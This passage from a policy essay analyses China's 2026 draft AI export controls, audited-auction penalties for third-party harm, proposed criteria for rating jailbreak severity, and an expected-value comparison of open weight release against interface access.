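On 16 October 2026 China published draft export controls that distinguish between transferring a technology and letting foreigners use it. The draft adds 23 AI technologies to China's export catalogue. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls cover overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology but not access through programming interfaces, websites or apps. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) identifies the most capable models as the main target. The public consultation closed on 15 November, but exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day the draft appeared.

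China's proposed controls would completely ban the export of some technologies. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, lists the core technologies of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence or critical infrastructure. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and not aimed at any particular country.

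The distinction between access and transfer makes sense if the purpose is to keep control of the technology, because a Chinese company that runs a model at home can still cut off a foreign customer. It fits less well with another stated purpose, preventing misuse such as the automatic creation of malicious software. A foreign attacker could use a model in China through its interface, and detection would depend on the company's own monitoring. Because access is excluded, the technology could also leave the country through distillation.

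The controls don't cover technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. This is sensible for models that anyone can already download, since restricting them would achieve nothing. But if publishing a new model were enough to exempt it, a company that couldn't get permission to send the weights to one foreign customer could get around the refusal by publishing them. The draft also offers simplified licensing for open-source exports, which suggests that some new releases would still need approval. Officials should apply the stricter test to the first release, because a refusal can't work once the weights are public.

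### Where the framework fits and where it fails

The framework fits the Windsurf case well, because a few identifiable companies were competing and the supplier cared which of them benefited. It fits less well when a model could help someone attack a power grid. The millions of likely victims cannot realistically bid against the attacker or negotiate with the developer, and most of them will not know about the danger beforehand, so someone has to represent them.

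Parker, Maayan and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Auctions*, propose one way to do this for advertising, where a sale can harm people who don't bid. The auctioneer audits the winners and penalises those whose advertisements do harm. They prove that this can make bidders take the harm into account. A developer could similarly audit its customers. If it audited one case in ten, the penalty would have to be ten times the harm for the average penalty to equal the harm.

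A penalty deters only customers who can pay it. If a company worth $100 million causes damage of $10 billion, it can cover at most 1% of the loss, and a criminal or a hostile government may pay nothing. To prevent very large harms, the developer or a government therefore has to refuse the transfer in advance. Compensation also means little to people who would die in a disaster, so it would be misleading to combine their losses with a company's profits in a single joint value.

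A refusal requires some estimate of the harm, and there is no public harm table for any of these models. Anthropic has proposed to companies including Amazon, Microsoft and Google that they rate jailbreaks by four criteria:

- how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can already do,
- how many kinds of attack it helps with,
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack,
- how easily people can find it.

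The first criterion comes closest to measuring harm against the status quo. These ratings could help companies and officials agree on which problems are urgent, but they would not show how much damage to expect or who would suffer it. The June order might have been narrower, or unnecessary, if both sides had already accepted such a scale.

When the harm is very uncertain, it helps to start with a transfer that the developer can reverse. Suppose a new model would be worth 10 to its users if released openly, but has a 20% chance of being dangerous and doing harm of 50. Open release then has an expected value of 10 − 0.2 × 50 = 0. Access through an interface would be worth only 7, because users couldn't modify the model. If the model proved dangerous, the developer would withdraw it after it had done harm of 10, and users would get nothing from it. The interface therefore has an expected value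 of 0.8 × 7 − 0.2 × 10 = 3.6.

Open release is better in this example only if the chance of danger is below about 9%. The interface also gives the developer time to learn whether the model is dangerous before deciding whether to publish the weights. That advantage is smaller if competitors can distil the model in the meantime, or if a similar model is already freely available.
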